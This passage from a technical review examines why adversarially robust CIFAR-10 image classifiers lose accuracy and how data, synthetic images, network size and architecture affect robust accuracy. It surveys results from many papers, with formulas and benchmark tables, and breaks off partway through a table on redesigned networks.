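Yang and colleagues measured distance in the L-infinity norm, which is also used to limit the attacker's changes. The smallest distance between two training images from different classes was 0.212, or about 54 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image from another class was 0.220.

An attacker can move each image by up to 8 steps, so two images can become the same picture only if they start within 16 steps of each other, a distance of 0.063. The closest pair in CIFAR-10 is more than three times that far apart.

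Yang and colleagues call data $r$-separated if any two examples from different classes are at least $2r$ apart. They prove that such data always allow a classifier with 100% standard accuracy and 100% robust accuracy against changes of up to $r$. Let $\mathcal{X}^{(i)}$ be the set of all images that can occur in class $i$. The classifier picks the class whose set is nearest to the image $x$:

$$g(x)=\arg\min_{i}\ \operatorname{dist}\big(x,\mathcal{X}^{(i)}\big)$$

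An unaltered picture of a cat is at distance 0 from the cat class and at least $2r$ from every other class. If an attacker moves the picture by $\epsilon$, each distance changes by at most $\epsilon$, so the picture is at most $\epsilon$ from the cat class and at least $2r-\epsilon$ from the others. The classifier is therefore still right if $\epsilon$ is less than $r$. With $2r = 0.212$ and $\epsilon = 0.031$, the picture is at most 0.031 from the cat class and at least 0.181 from the others.

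The proof works because the classifier's scores change only gradually as the image changes, a property called local Lipschitzness. Ordinary networks lack this property. Yang and colleagues estimated how fast each network's outputs could change within the budget, and got 426 for an ordinary network and 13 for one trained with TRADES.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a neural network could represent such a classifier. They trained a WideResNet-40-10 with access to the test images, and it reached 100.00% standard accuracy and 99.99% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.031. They acknowledge that seeing the test images is an unfair advantage, but the result suggests that existing networks are flexible enough to be both accurate and robust on these 10,000 images.

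### From a sample to all images

The classifier in the proof is built from every image that could occur in each class, but CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 examples. Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the underlying distribution. They argue that any closer pairs are rare enough not to appear in the test set, so high scores on that set should still be possible.

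However, a wide separation in a sample is weaker evidence than it looks. Two images are close in the L-infinity norm only if all 3,072 values nearly match, which is rare whatever their labels. In the invented problem of Tsipras and colleagues, a shift of 0.11 provably prevents a classifier from being both highly accurate and robust. Yet in a sample of 50,000 inputs with 3,072 weak features, the closest two with different labels would typically be about 3.8 apart. That is 17 times the distance that two shifts of 0.11 can cover, so this sample would look much better separated than CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues point out that the full distribution in this problem is not separated, since its normal distributions overlap, but measuring the distances in the sample would not reveal this.

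A test with random labels raises the same doubt about CIFAR-10. When Yang and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the smallest distance between differently labelled training images fell from 0.212 to 0.125, which suggests that the closest pairs of images tend to share a class. The average distance to the nearest differently labelled training image hardly changed, from 0.479 to 0.476. Because 0.125 is still about twice 0.063, the same construction gives a classifier that is perfectly robust on the randomly labelled training images, even though no classifier could predict the random label of a new image better than by guessing.

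The separation therefore rules out a direct contradiction between the training examples, but it does not show that anyone can learn a robust classifier from them. Yang and colleagues' own networks performed very poorly on new images. The table gives results for a WideResNet-40-10 under a ten-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.031. Robust accuracy on the training images is the robust test accuracy plus the gap that Yang and colleagues reported.

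| Training method | Standard accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.81% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 83.51% | 93.45% | 43.51% |
| TRADES | 84.46% | 91.23% | 48.58% |
| TRADES with dropout | 84.69% | 78.81% | 52.32% |

With adversarial training, the network was robust on 93% of the images it had trained on but on only 44% of new ones. Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network at each training step, narrowed the gap for TRADES by 16 points, but only about four of those came from better results on test images and the other 12 from worse results on training images.

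*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion with networks whose robustness can be proved. These networks are 1-Lipschitz, meaning their outputs never change by more than their inputs do, so if the correct class leads by enough, no permitted change to the input can overturn that lead. The paper concludes that researchers struggle to learn robust classifiers that generalise well, and it emphasises the amount of training data.

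### How correct examples can increase error

Overfitting explains why robustness fails on new images, but it is less obvious why adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered ones. If a perturbed image of a cat still shows a cat, training on it with the label "cat" gives the network correct information. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues show that correct information can still lower a classifier's accuracy when there is too little of it.

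Their example uses linear regression, which predicts a number instead of a class. Each input has three features, and the target is a weighted sum of them. The true weights are $(1, 0, 1)$, and the only training example is the input $(0, 0, 1)$ with target 1. Many sets of weights fit it. A common rule is to choose the weights with the smallest length, which gives $(0, 0, 1)$.

Suppose an attacker can change the input to $(1, 1, 0)$. The true target is still 1, so the perturbation is what Raghunathan and colleagues call consistent. Robust training adds this input as a second example. The shortest weights that fit both examples are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 1)$, because the rule divides the weight equally between the first two features. The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was exactly right, is now off by a half.

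How much this matters depends on how much each feature varies in ordinary inputs. If the features are uncorrelated with mean zero and variances $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$, the average squared error is the sum of each feature's variance times the squared error in its weight. Suppose $\lambda_1$ is 1 and $\lambda_2$ is 10. Before the extra example, the error on unaltered inputs is $1 \times 1^2 + 10 \times 0^2 = 1$. Adding the example, even though it is correct, raises this error to $1 \times 0.5^2 + 10 \times 0.5^2 = 2.75$.

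For true weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ with a positive sum, the extra example increases the error exactly when

$$\lambda_2(\theta_1-3\theta_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta_1-\theta_2).$$

Accuracy and robustness do not conflict in principle here, since the true weights give zero error with or without an attacker. The loss also disappears with more data. If the training set gains the input $(1, 0, 0)$ with target 1, the shortest weights that fit all three examples are the true ones, $(1, 0, 1)$. In general, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the extra examples cannot increase the error on unaltered inputs once the examples together cover every direction in the input space. They also prove that self-training with unlimited unlabelled inputs avoids the loss in linear regression.

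CIFAR-10 networks are not linear and have ten classes, but Raghunathan and colleagues argue that the example is still a better guide to them than the theorems of inherent conflict, because people label perturbed images correctly and large networks can fit even random labels. They also found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduces accuracy less when there are more labelled images, which fits this explanation. But the explanation assumes that permitted perturbations never change what a picture shows. If some do, more data cannot remove the whole loss.

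### A different definition of robust error

Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attribute the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the quantity that adversarial training minimises. Suppose a blurry picture $x$ has a 90% probability of being a cat, and a slightly different picture $x'$, within the attacker's budget, has a 60% probability. A network that reports these probabilities is exactly right, but adversarial training penalises it because its output on $x'$ doesn't match the label probabilities of $x$.

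In symbols, let $p(y|x)$ be the true probability of each label and $p_\theta(y|x)$ the network's estimate. The usual robust error and Pang and colleagues' alternative, called SCORE (self-consistent robust error), are

$$R_{\text{usual}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big],\qquad R_{\text{SCORE}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x'}\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x')\,\|\,p_\theta(y|x')\big)\Big].$$

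Both measures take the worst $x'$ within the budget. The only difference is that SCORE compares the network's output on $x'$ with the true probabilities for $x'$ itself. A network that outputs the true probabilities everywhere has a SCORE of zero, so the most accurate network is also the most robust.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the true probabilities for altered images. Pang and colleagues get around this by replacing KL with a true distance, one that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. They then prove that

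$$\big|R_{\text{usual}}-C\big|\ \le\ R_{\text{SCORE}}\ \le\ R_{\text{usual}}+C,$$

where $C$ measures how much the true probabilities change within the budget, on average over images. While the usual error is large, reducing it also lowers the upper limit on SCORE. Once it drops below $C$, any further reduction raises the lower limit on SCORE, and the network becomes smoother than the truth. In a toy problem where $C$ was about 0.12, SCORE started to rise when the usual error reached about that value.

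For CIFAR-10, Pang and colleagues replaced the KL penalty in TRADES with a squared difference, which worked better in practice than a plain distance. They compared their results with an earlier WideResNet-70-16 that also used one million synthetic images and had 86.94% standard accuracy and 63.58% robust accuracy. With one penalty weight, their version reached 89.01% standard and 63.35% robust accuracy. With another, it reached 88.57% and 63.74%, which improved on both of the earlier model's figures with half as many passes through the training data.

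Some of this gain may come from the weight of the penalty rather than the new definition. When Pang and colleagues kept the squared difference but lowered the weight from 6 to 3 on a smaller network, standard accuracy rose from 86.64% to 88.60% while robust accuracy barely changed. Runs on ResNet-18 without synthetic images better isolate the effect of changing the loss. In those runs, using the squared difference in TRADES raised standard accuracy from 81.47% to 83.50% and robust accuracy from 49.14% to 49.44%.

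The new definition does not change how RobustBench scores a classifier. Pang and colleagues assume that the most probable label stays the same for every perturbation within the budget, even when its probability changes, and under that assumption SCORE gives the same test as before. The definition could therefore help train a better network, but it cannot make 80% easier to reach. Pang and colleagues also concede that a trade-off persists in practice when training data are limited. The record network of 2024 used the ordinary TRADES loss and scored about ten points higher under attack, so the usual definition had not kept robust accuracy at 63%.

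### Evidence from trained networks

Standard and robust accuracy have risen together on RobustBench, even among networks of the same size. If the data forced a steep trade-off, robust accuracy could not keep rising without a fall in standard accuracy. In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained a WideResNet-28-10 with 20 million synthetic images and reached a standard accuracy of 92.44% and a robust accuracy of 67.31%, which are 2.75 and 7.78 points higher than Carmon and colleagues' 2019 results with the same architecture.

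Better training has improved the available combinations of accuracy and robustness, but there still appears to be a trade-off between them. Another WideResNet-28-10 from 2023 has a standard accuracy of 93.69%, higher than Wang and colleagues' figure, but a robust accuracy of only 63.89%.

Mixed classifiers make the choice less costly by combining an accurate network with a robust one. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, average the probabilities from the two:

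$$(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{std}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{rob}}(x)$$

Here $p_{\text{std}}$ comes from an ordinarily trained network, $p_{\text{rob}}$ comes from a robust one, and $\alpha$ is the weight on the robust network. Bai and colleagues also rescale the ordinary network's output so that its chosen class has probability 1. When the two networks disagree, the mixture gives the robust network's answer only if the robust network assigns its own choice a higher probability than the ordinary network's choice, by a margin of more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, this margin is 0.67. If $\alpha$ is below a half, the margin would have to be greater than 1, which is impossible, so the mixture always gives the ordinary network's answer.

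This works because robust networks tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. On unaltered images, the robust network's mistakes usually have low confidence, so the ordinary network can correct them. Under attack, the ordinary network is confidently wrong, but the robust network is often confident enough to outweigh it. Bai and colleagues increase this difference in confidence by transforming the robust network's output with a function that has only three adjustable parameters, and neither network needs further training.

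The mixture has a standard accuracy of 95.19% on CIFAR-10. Its robust accuracy is 70.08% under AutoAttack and 69.71% under a version that Bai and colleagues adapted to attack the mixture. The best single network on RobustBench trained with the same number of synthetic images, 50 million, has a standard accuracy of 93.27% and a robust accuracy of 71.07%. The mixture is therefore 1.92 points more accurate than that network on unaltered images and 1.36 points less accurate under the adapted attack. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Bai and colleagues gained 7.86 points of standard accuracy over the best single robust network and lost 0.87 points of robust accuracy. A mixture can therefore avoid much of the usual loss in standard accuracy, but it gives up about one point of robust accuracy.

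### The cost measured by VanillaBench

Bunzel designed VanillaBench to measure how much standard accuracy robust networks lose. He took 186 robust networks from RobustBench, including the 98 for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and subtracted several reference accuracies from each one's standard accuracy. These include the accuracies of the best and median ordinary classifiers, the best ordinary classifier available in the year the robust network was published, and an ordinary network of the same architecture.

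On average, the 98 CIFAR-10 networks are 12.01 points below the best ordinary classifier but only 7.59 points below the reference for their own architecture. More than a third of the 12.01-point gap therefore comes from comparing different architectures. No robust network in this group matches its architecture's reference.

Many of the comparisons by architecture use a related architecture rather than the same one. Bunzel found a published figure for the same architecture in only 41 cases, where the gaps run from 2.18 to 15.76 points and average 7.92. One of his captions gives a range of 4.8 to 7.8 points for these direct matches, which contradicts his results table. He used a related architecture for another 55 networks, and including them lowers the smallest gap to 0.11 points. That gap is for an earlier mixed classifier, half of which is an ordinary network, with a standard accuracy of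 95.23%. He compared WideResNet-70-16, one of the most common architectures near the top of the leaderboard, with a smaller WideResNet-40-8.

The reference accuracies also come from separate publications with different training procedures. For WideResNet-28-10, Bunzel uses 96.00%, but the ordinary network of that type on RobustBench has 94.78%. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has a standard accuracy of 92.16%, which is 3.84 points below Bunzel's figure and 2.62 points below the RobustBench one. That model was also trained on 20 million synthetic images, so neither comparison isolates the effect of adversarial training.

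Raghunathan and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using WideResNet-28-10 and the same 500,000 unlabelled images for each method. Standard accuracy was 96.4% with ordinary self-training and 91.8% with self-training and adversarial training, a gap of 4.6 points. VanillaBench confirms that such gaps are widespread, but it cannot identify the cause, because an inherent conflict between accuracy and robustness would produce them and so would a shortage of data.

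### Why standard accuracy does not explain the 20-point gap

The loss in standard accuracy is the difference between two networks' accuracy on the same unaltered images. The record network's 19.97-point gap between standard and robust accuracy is how much accuracy that one network loses when an attacker alters the images. Zhang and colleagues call this gap boundary error.

Suppose a new method eliminated the loss in standard accuracy and brought the record network up to 99.5%, the level of the best ordinary classifier. The network would then label another 582 unaltered test images correctly. Even if all of those images were also robust and no other image became less robust, robust accuracy would rise only from 73.71% to 79.53%, which is 47 images short of 80%. If the new images were only as robust as those the network already labels correctly, of which 79% survive the attack, robust accuracy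 would be about 78.3%.

Even this looks optimistic given the mixed classifier's results. It labels more unaltered images correctly than any single robust network on the leaderboard, but its robust accuracy is lower than the best single networks'. The gap between its two scores is 25.48 points, wider than the record network's. A classifier that reaches 80% will almost certainly have to keep more of its correct answers under attack.

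## The argument for more data and larger models

Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained networks were much more robust on their training images than on new ones. CIFAR-10 may have too few images for networks to learn robustness, or the networks may have too few parameters (adjustable weights) to represent a robust classifier. The RobustBench leaderboard suggests that data matters a great deal. Its highest robust accuracy for a network trained without extra real or synthetic images is 58.09%, more than 15 points below the record.

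### Why robustness can take more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a learner may need many more examples for robustness than for standard accuracy. In their problem, the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\theta + \sigma g.$$

Here $\theta$ is an unknown vector of $d$ numbers, $g$ is a vector of independent, normally distributed noise values with standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ scales the noise. The Euclidean length of $\theta$ is $\sqrt{d}$, so a typical coordinate has magnitude about 1.

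A single example gives a rough estimate of $\theta$, namely $w = yx$. The learner then classifies a new input by the sign of its dot product with $w$.

Suppose $d$ is 3,072, every coordinate of $\theta$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and $\sigma$ is 4.5. Each coordinate of $w$ is mostly noise. But over all the coordinates, the signal adds up to about 3,072 in favour of the correct label, while the noise largely cancels, leaving a standard deviation of about 1,200, so the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

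An attacker with a budget of 0.25 moves each coordinate against the sign of its weight, which lowers the total by 0.25 times the sum of the absolute weights. Noise raises the average absolute weight from 1 to 3.7, so the attack removes about 2,800 of the 3,072, and accuracy falls to about 58%. Averaging ten examples cancels much of the noise and lowers the average absolute weight to 1.4. The same attack then removes only about 1,100, and robust accuracy is above 99.9%.

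In general, Schmidt and colleagues let $\sigma$ grow in proportion to $d^{1/4}$, so that one example is still enough for 99% standard accuracy. For a fixed budget $\varepsilon$ of up to a quarter, the number of examples $n$ that robustness requires then satisfies

$$\frac{c}{\log d}\ \le\ \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}\ \le\ c',$$

where $c$ and $c'$ are constants. Apart from the logarithm, a hundred times as many dimensions means ten times as many examples.

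The lower limit applies to every learning method. With too few examples, every coordinate of the learner's best estimate of $\theta$ is smaller than the budget, so the attacker can subtract this estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. Given what the learner knows, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, and no classifier can do better than chance.

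In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the limit on robust accuracy held even with unlimited data. Here, a classifier built with knowledge of $\theta$ could be almost perfectly accurate and robust, so more examples remove the limit.

The formula cannot predict how many images CIFAR-10 needs. With 3,072 dimensions and a budget of 8/255, the theorem requires only one example, even for robustness. But the two class averages in the theorem's problem typically differ by 2 in each coordinate, whereas those in CIFAR-10 can differ by at most 1 because pixel values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is therefore larger relative to this difference on CIFAR-10.

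The number of training examples needed for robustness also depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues describe a second problem in which every coordinate is $+1$ or $-1$. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of these values undoes any attack that changes each coordinate by less than 1, so one example is enough for both standard and robust accuracy. A similar thresholding layer helped on MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

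Their experiments with real images also suggest a shortage of data. On CIFAR-10, an adversarially trained WideResNet fitted the attacked training images almost perfectly but had a robust test accuracy of only 47%. When they trained networks on subsets of SVHN, a set of more than 600,000 pictures of house numbers, standard accuracy stopped improving with far fewer training images than robust accuracy did.

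### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that training for longer harms test accuracy in adversarial training, though it rarely does in ordinary training. They repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy throughout with a ten-step PGD attack. They reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, after 100 and 150 passes through the training images.

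Accuracy on attacked test images reached 56.8% shortly after the first reduction in the learning rate. It then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while accuracy on attacked training images kept rising. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. They found it on four datasets, and smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent it.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training where robust accuracy was highest. It raised robust accuracy by eight points, enough to match TRADES, whose reported 56.6% also depended on stopping early. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the recent gains from new training algorithms.

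Using test images to choose when to stop training gives an unfair advantage, but it was small here. A ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of 53.1% when the stopping point was chosen using 1,000 held-out training images, and 53.3% when it was chosen using the test images.

Rice and colleagues also tried penalties on large weights, masking parts of images, and blending pairs of images. None of these improved much on early stopping, but adding 500,000 images did, raising ResNet-18's best robust accuracy during training to 59.8%. Wider networks still overfitted, but their best robust accuracy was higher.

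Robust overfitting almost disappears with enough data. Wang and colleagues compared training with and without 20 million synthetic images in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Robust accuracy peaked before the 90th of 400 passes without the synthetic images, but when they were added, the best network came at the end of training and stopping early brought little benefit. This is good evidence that robust overfitting comes from a shortage of training images.

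### How large a robust network must be

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a function can fit its training data closely and also be smooth only if it has very many parameters. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input, where the L2 norm gives the size of the input change. For $n$ examples with $d$ dimensions and a function $f$ with $p$ parameters, the law is roughly

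$$\operatorname{Lip}(f)\ \gtrsim\ \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. Fitting $n$ examples at all takes only about $n$ parameters, but fitting them with a Lipschitz constant near 1 takes about $nd$.

The proof starts with one fixed function that has Lipschitz constant $L$. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every input, so the probability that it matches $n$ random labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A family of functions with $p$ parameters contains roughly $e^{p}$ functions that differ meaningfully, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit the labels, $p$ must be at least about $nd/L^2$.

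The law has three assumptions. The values of smooth functions of the inputs must cluster tightly around their averages, a property called isoperimetry. The labels must contain some real noise. The function must change only gradually as its parameters change, and no parameter can be extremely large. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) does not require the first assumption, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to functions with several outputs, such as a classifier that scores ten classes.

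If $d$ is 3,072, the number of pixel values in each image, then $nd$ is about 154 million for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The record network has 366 million parameters. If the 300 million synthetic images count too, $nd$ exceeds 900 billion. But this value of $d$ is probably too high, because pixels in real images do not vary independently.

Bubeck and Sellke made a similar comparison for MNIST, though they call it highly speculative. They assumed an effective dimension of 15 to 150, so the law predicts that a robust network needs roughly one to ten million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at three million. The prediction is therefore somewhat high, but closer than the rule of one parameter per example.

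The law concerns fitting training images, not robust accuracy on new ones, and it uses the L2 norm instead of L-infinity. It also does not necessarily apply when training stops before the network fits the noise in the labels, which Bubeck and Sellke connect to the success of early stopping. The law is a good reason to expect that size helps, but it does not give the network size needed to reach 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

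Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) proved in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* that a network with about $Nd$ parameters can be perfectly robust on $N$ well-separated training examples. For low robust error on new examples, however, the number of parameters may have to grow exponentially with $d$, even in some problems where a flat boundary separates the two classes perfectly.

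In Li and colleagues' construction, all coordinates but the last place a point on a grid. The last coordinate is slightly above one half for one class and slightly below it for the other, so it alone gives the label of an unaltered point. But an attacker can erase this difference with a tiny shift, so a robust classifier must get the label from the grid position instead. The labels of the grid positions are arbitrary, so the classifier has to store each one separately, and the number of positions is exponential in $d$.

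Perfect robustness at 8/255 requires the classes to be at least 0.063 apart. At that separation, the bound for 3,072 dimensions is around $10^{615}$ parameters, ignoring a constant. Nobody could build such a network, but the bound may have little relevance to CIFAR-10, because its labels are not assigned arbitrarily to positions on a grid.

Li and colleagues also give a bound for data on a curved surface with only $k$ dimensions, where the attacker must stay on the surface:

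$$\Big(2\epsilon\sqrt{d/k}\Big)^{-k/2}$$

Here $2\epsilon$ is the distance between the classes. Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for the effective dimension of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. If $k$ is also 40 for CIFAR-10, the formula gives about 160,000 parameters, again ignoring a constant. That is less than 1/2,000 of the record network's size.

Li and colleagues conjecture that low robust accuracy comes from the limited expressive power of networks rather than from poor training algorithms. Their theorems show that this is possible, but given these numbers, they do not show that it is true of CIFAR-10.

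### Extra real images

Robustness takes more examples in Schmidt's theory, but Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, for the same Gaussian problem, not all of them need labels. The learner builds a rough classifier from a few labelled examples and uses it to guess the labels of many more. Some guesses are wrong, but if clearly more than half are right, the average of the examples still points towards $\theta$, and the noise in it shrinks as the number of examples grows.

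Carmon and colleagues supplemented CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, which they used a classifier to select from the 80 Million Tiny Images collection. They labelled these images with an ordinary network's predictions, then trained a WideResNet-28-10 on both sets with the TRADES loss. Its robust accuracy was 62.5% under their PGD attack, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. The gain was similar under AutoAttack, and standard accuracy rose by almost five points.

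The extra images were not enough without adversarial training. An ordinary network trained on the same 550,000 images had a robust accuracy of zero.

Correct labels would have added little. When Carmon and colleagues trained on 531,000 extra SVHN images, using the true labels instead of guessed ones improved accuracy by at most one percentage point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images did.

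The relevance of the unlabelled examples matters more. In the Gaussian problem, if only half of them are relevant to the task, the learner needs twice as many relevant examples as it would if all of them were. This is why Carmon and colleagues had to select images instead of using the whole collection.

Pretraining on another dataset has helped less. A 2019 WideResNet-28-10 that used adversarial pretraining has a robust accuracy of 54.92% on RobustBench, 4.61 points below the network of the same type from Carmon and colleagues. Selecting among the existing images also brings modest gains. The 58.09% network mentioned at the start of this section is a WideResNet-34-20 from *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training* (2024). An earlier network of that type, also trained without extra data, scored 56.82%.

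### Larger networks and synthetic images

Gowal and colleagues varied both network size and data in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020). Without extra images, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% robust accuracy, only 0.32 points more than the shallower WideResNet-34-20. With extra real images, the deeper network reached 65.87%.

In 2021, two papers replaced the real images with synthetic ones. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues) used one million, and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues) used 100 million. In 2023, Wang and colleagues used fewer images from a better diffusion model, a type of generator that starts with random noise and removes it step by step.

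The table shows robust accuracies from RobustBench for these four papers. Each column has a single architecture, with the smallest network on the left.

| Extra training images | ResNet-18 | WideResNet-28-10 | WideResNet-70-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | – | – | 57.14% |
| Real (Gowal and colleagues, 2020) | – | 62.76% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic (Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) | 56.66% | 60.73% | 64.20% |
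| 100 million synthetic (Gowal and colleagues, 2021) | 58.50% | 63.38% | 66.10% |
| 20 million synthetic (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | – | 67.31% | – |
| 50 million synthetic (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | – | – | 70.69% |

Larger networks do better in every row that allows a comparison. Going from WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 adds between 2.7 and 3.5 points. Data has a larger effect. On WideResNet-70-16, using 50 million good extra images instead of none adds 13.55 points.

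Image quality seems to matter more than quantity. Going from one million to 100 million images in 2021 added only about two points on WideResNet-70-16. Wang and colleagues then gained 4.59 points on the same model with half as many images, and 3.93 points on WideResNet-28-10 with a fifth as many. The papers also differ in other training details, so not all of these gains come from the images.

### The training recipe of the 2024 record

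Bartoldson and colleagues combined a larger network with more and better images. They used a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million parameters and generated 300 million images, 100 million from each of three generators. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far synthetic images differ statistically from real ones, and all three generators had low scores of 1.82, 1.76 and 1.65.

The network trained on 500 million images, counting repeats. One in eight was a real CIFAR-10 image, so each of the 50,000 real images appeared about 1,250 times, while each synthetic image appeared less than twice on average. A ten-step PGD attack with a step size of 2/255 produced the altered copy of each image, and the TRADES penalty had a weight of 5.

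The recipe also used common techniques such as label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by replacing the target of 100% certainty with a slightly lower one. It used weight averaging, in which the final network's weights are a running average of the weights during training. The learning rate fell gradually along a cosine curve. Most of these settings came from Wang and colleagues, so the improvement from 70.69% to 73.71% came mainly from the size of the network and the data.

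A second network shows that size by itself is not the main constraint. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the best division of computing power between network size and number of images, and concluded that the network from Wang and colleagues was too large for the amount of data it had seen. They trained a smaller one with the same total computing power and more images:

| Network | Parameters | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
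|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 (Wang and colleagues, 2023) | 267 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-82-8 (Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 79 million | 93.11% | 71.59% |

The smaller network is 0.9 points more robust with less than a third of the parameters, which suggests that networks at this level already have the capacity to represent a more robust classifier. The two networks were trained on images from different generators, so better images may explain part of the gain.

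### When more data can hurt

More data does not always help adversarial training. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) found that, for linear classifiers on Gaussian data, more training examples can make a robust classifier worse on unaltered inputs when the attacker is strong.

Suppose the class average is 0.2 in every coordinate and the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.25. The attacker can then cancel the signal everywhere, so with unlimited data, adversarial training gives every coordinate zero weight and the classifier learns nothing. With only a few examples, noise makes the average in some coordinates appear larger than 0.25 in magnitude. Most of these averages have the correct sign, so a classifier that relies on those coordinates does better than chance on unaltered inputs.

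CIFAR-10 does not seem to be in this situation. The extra images that Carmon and colleagues used raised both standard and robust accuracy. The record network classifies almost three quarters of the images correctly under attack, so an attacker limited to 8/255 cannot erase all the useful signal. More data could still lead a network to ignore some fragile patterns, but any such loss has been smaller than the overall gain.

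### What synthetic images can add

A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 has no information about other photographs, so it is surprising that its images help so much.

In the Gaussian problem, generated examples would not get around the lower limit that Schmidt and colleagues proved on the number of examples needed. The limit covers any procedure that turns $n$ examples into a classifier, including one that first trains a generator on those examples and then trains a classifier on the generator's output. The generator draws new examples around its own estimate of $\theta$, so generating more of them only brings their average closer to that estimate, including its error.

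Training on synthetic images has greatly improved adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10. If the generators were trained only on CIFAR-10, its 50,000 real training images must contain more information about robust classification than earlier adversarial training extracted. A diffusion model includes assumptions about how images vary, and it turns what it has learned into millions of separate examples, which are harder for a network to memorise than the original 50,000.

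A network can train well on synthetic images alone once the generator has learned from the real ones. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network on 300 million synthetic images and no CIFAR-10 images, using each image once. Its robust accuracy was 71.7%, higher than the 70.69% that Wang and colleagues reached with both real and synthetic images.

CIFAR-10's 50,000 photographs allow more than the 58.09% achieved without extra images, and may allow more than 73.71%. But a generator's mistakes do not average out as it produces more images, and each additional image from a fixed generator should eventually add almost nothing. Further progress with generated images then depends on better generators or more real photographs.

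## The argument for different architectures and defences

Some researchers think adversarial training of WideResNets, a 2016 design, limits robustness, rather than CIFAR-10 or the amount of data. Several groups have kept adversarial training and changed the architecture. Others have added a component to a trained network, or cleaned up the image before classifying it. The added components have produced the highest claimed scores, up to 78.13%, but stronger attacks have lowered many of these scores.

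### Redesigned convolutional networks

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for design rules by adversarially training many networks on ImageNet, then tested the rules on CIFAR-10. One rule is that robust networks should be deep and narrow. A residual network has several stages, and stage $i$ has $D_i$ blocks with $W_i$ channels each, where a channel is one of the feature maps that a layer computes side by side. For a network with $n$ stages, Peng and colleagues define

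$$\text{width-depth ratio}=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\frac{W_i}{D_i}.$$

The sum leaves out the last stage because making that stage smaller improves robustness. The best networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5, while the widely used ResNet-50 has a ratio of 32. The redesigned ResNet-50 has 5, 8 and 13 blocks in its first three stages, with widths of 36, 72 and 140, which gives a ratio of 9.

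The other rules concern the network's components. The first layers should shrink the image gradually with overlapping filters instead of cutting it into separate patches. Each block should include a squeeze-and-excitation unit, which strengthens or weakens whole channels according to the overall content of the image. A smooth activation function should replace the usual ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero. Together, the rules raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 30.59% to 39.65% under a PGD attack with a budget of 4/255.

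The gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack for networks that trained on synthetic images.

| Network | Synthetic images | Original design | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
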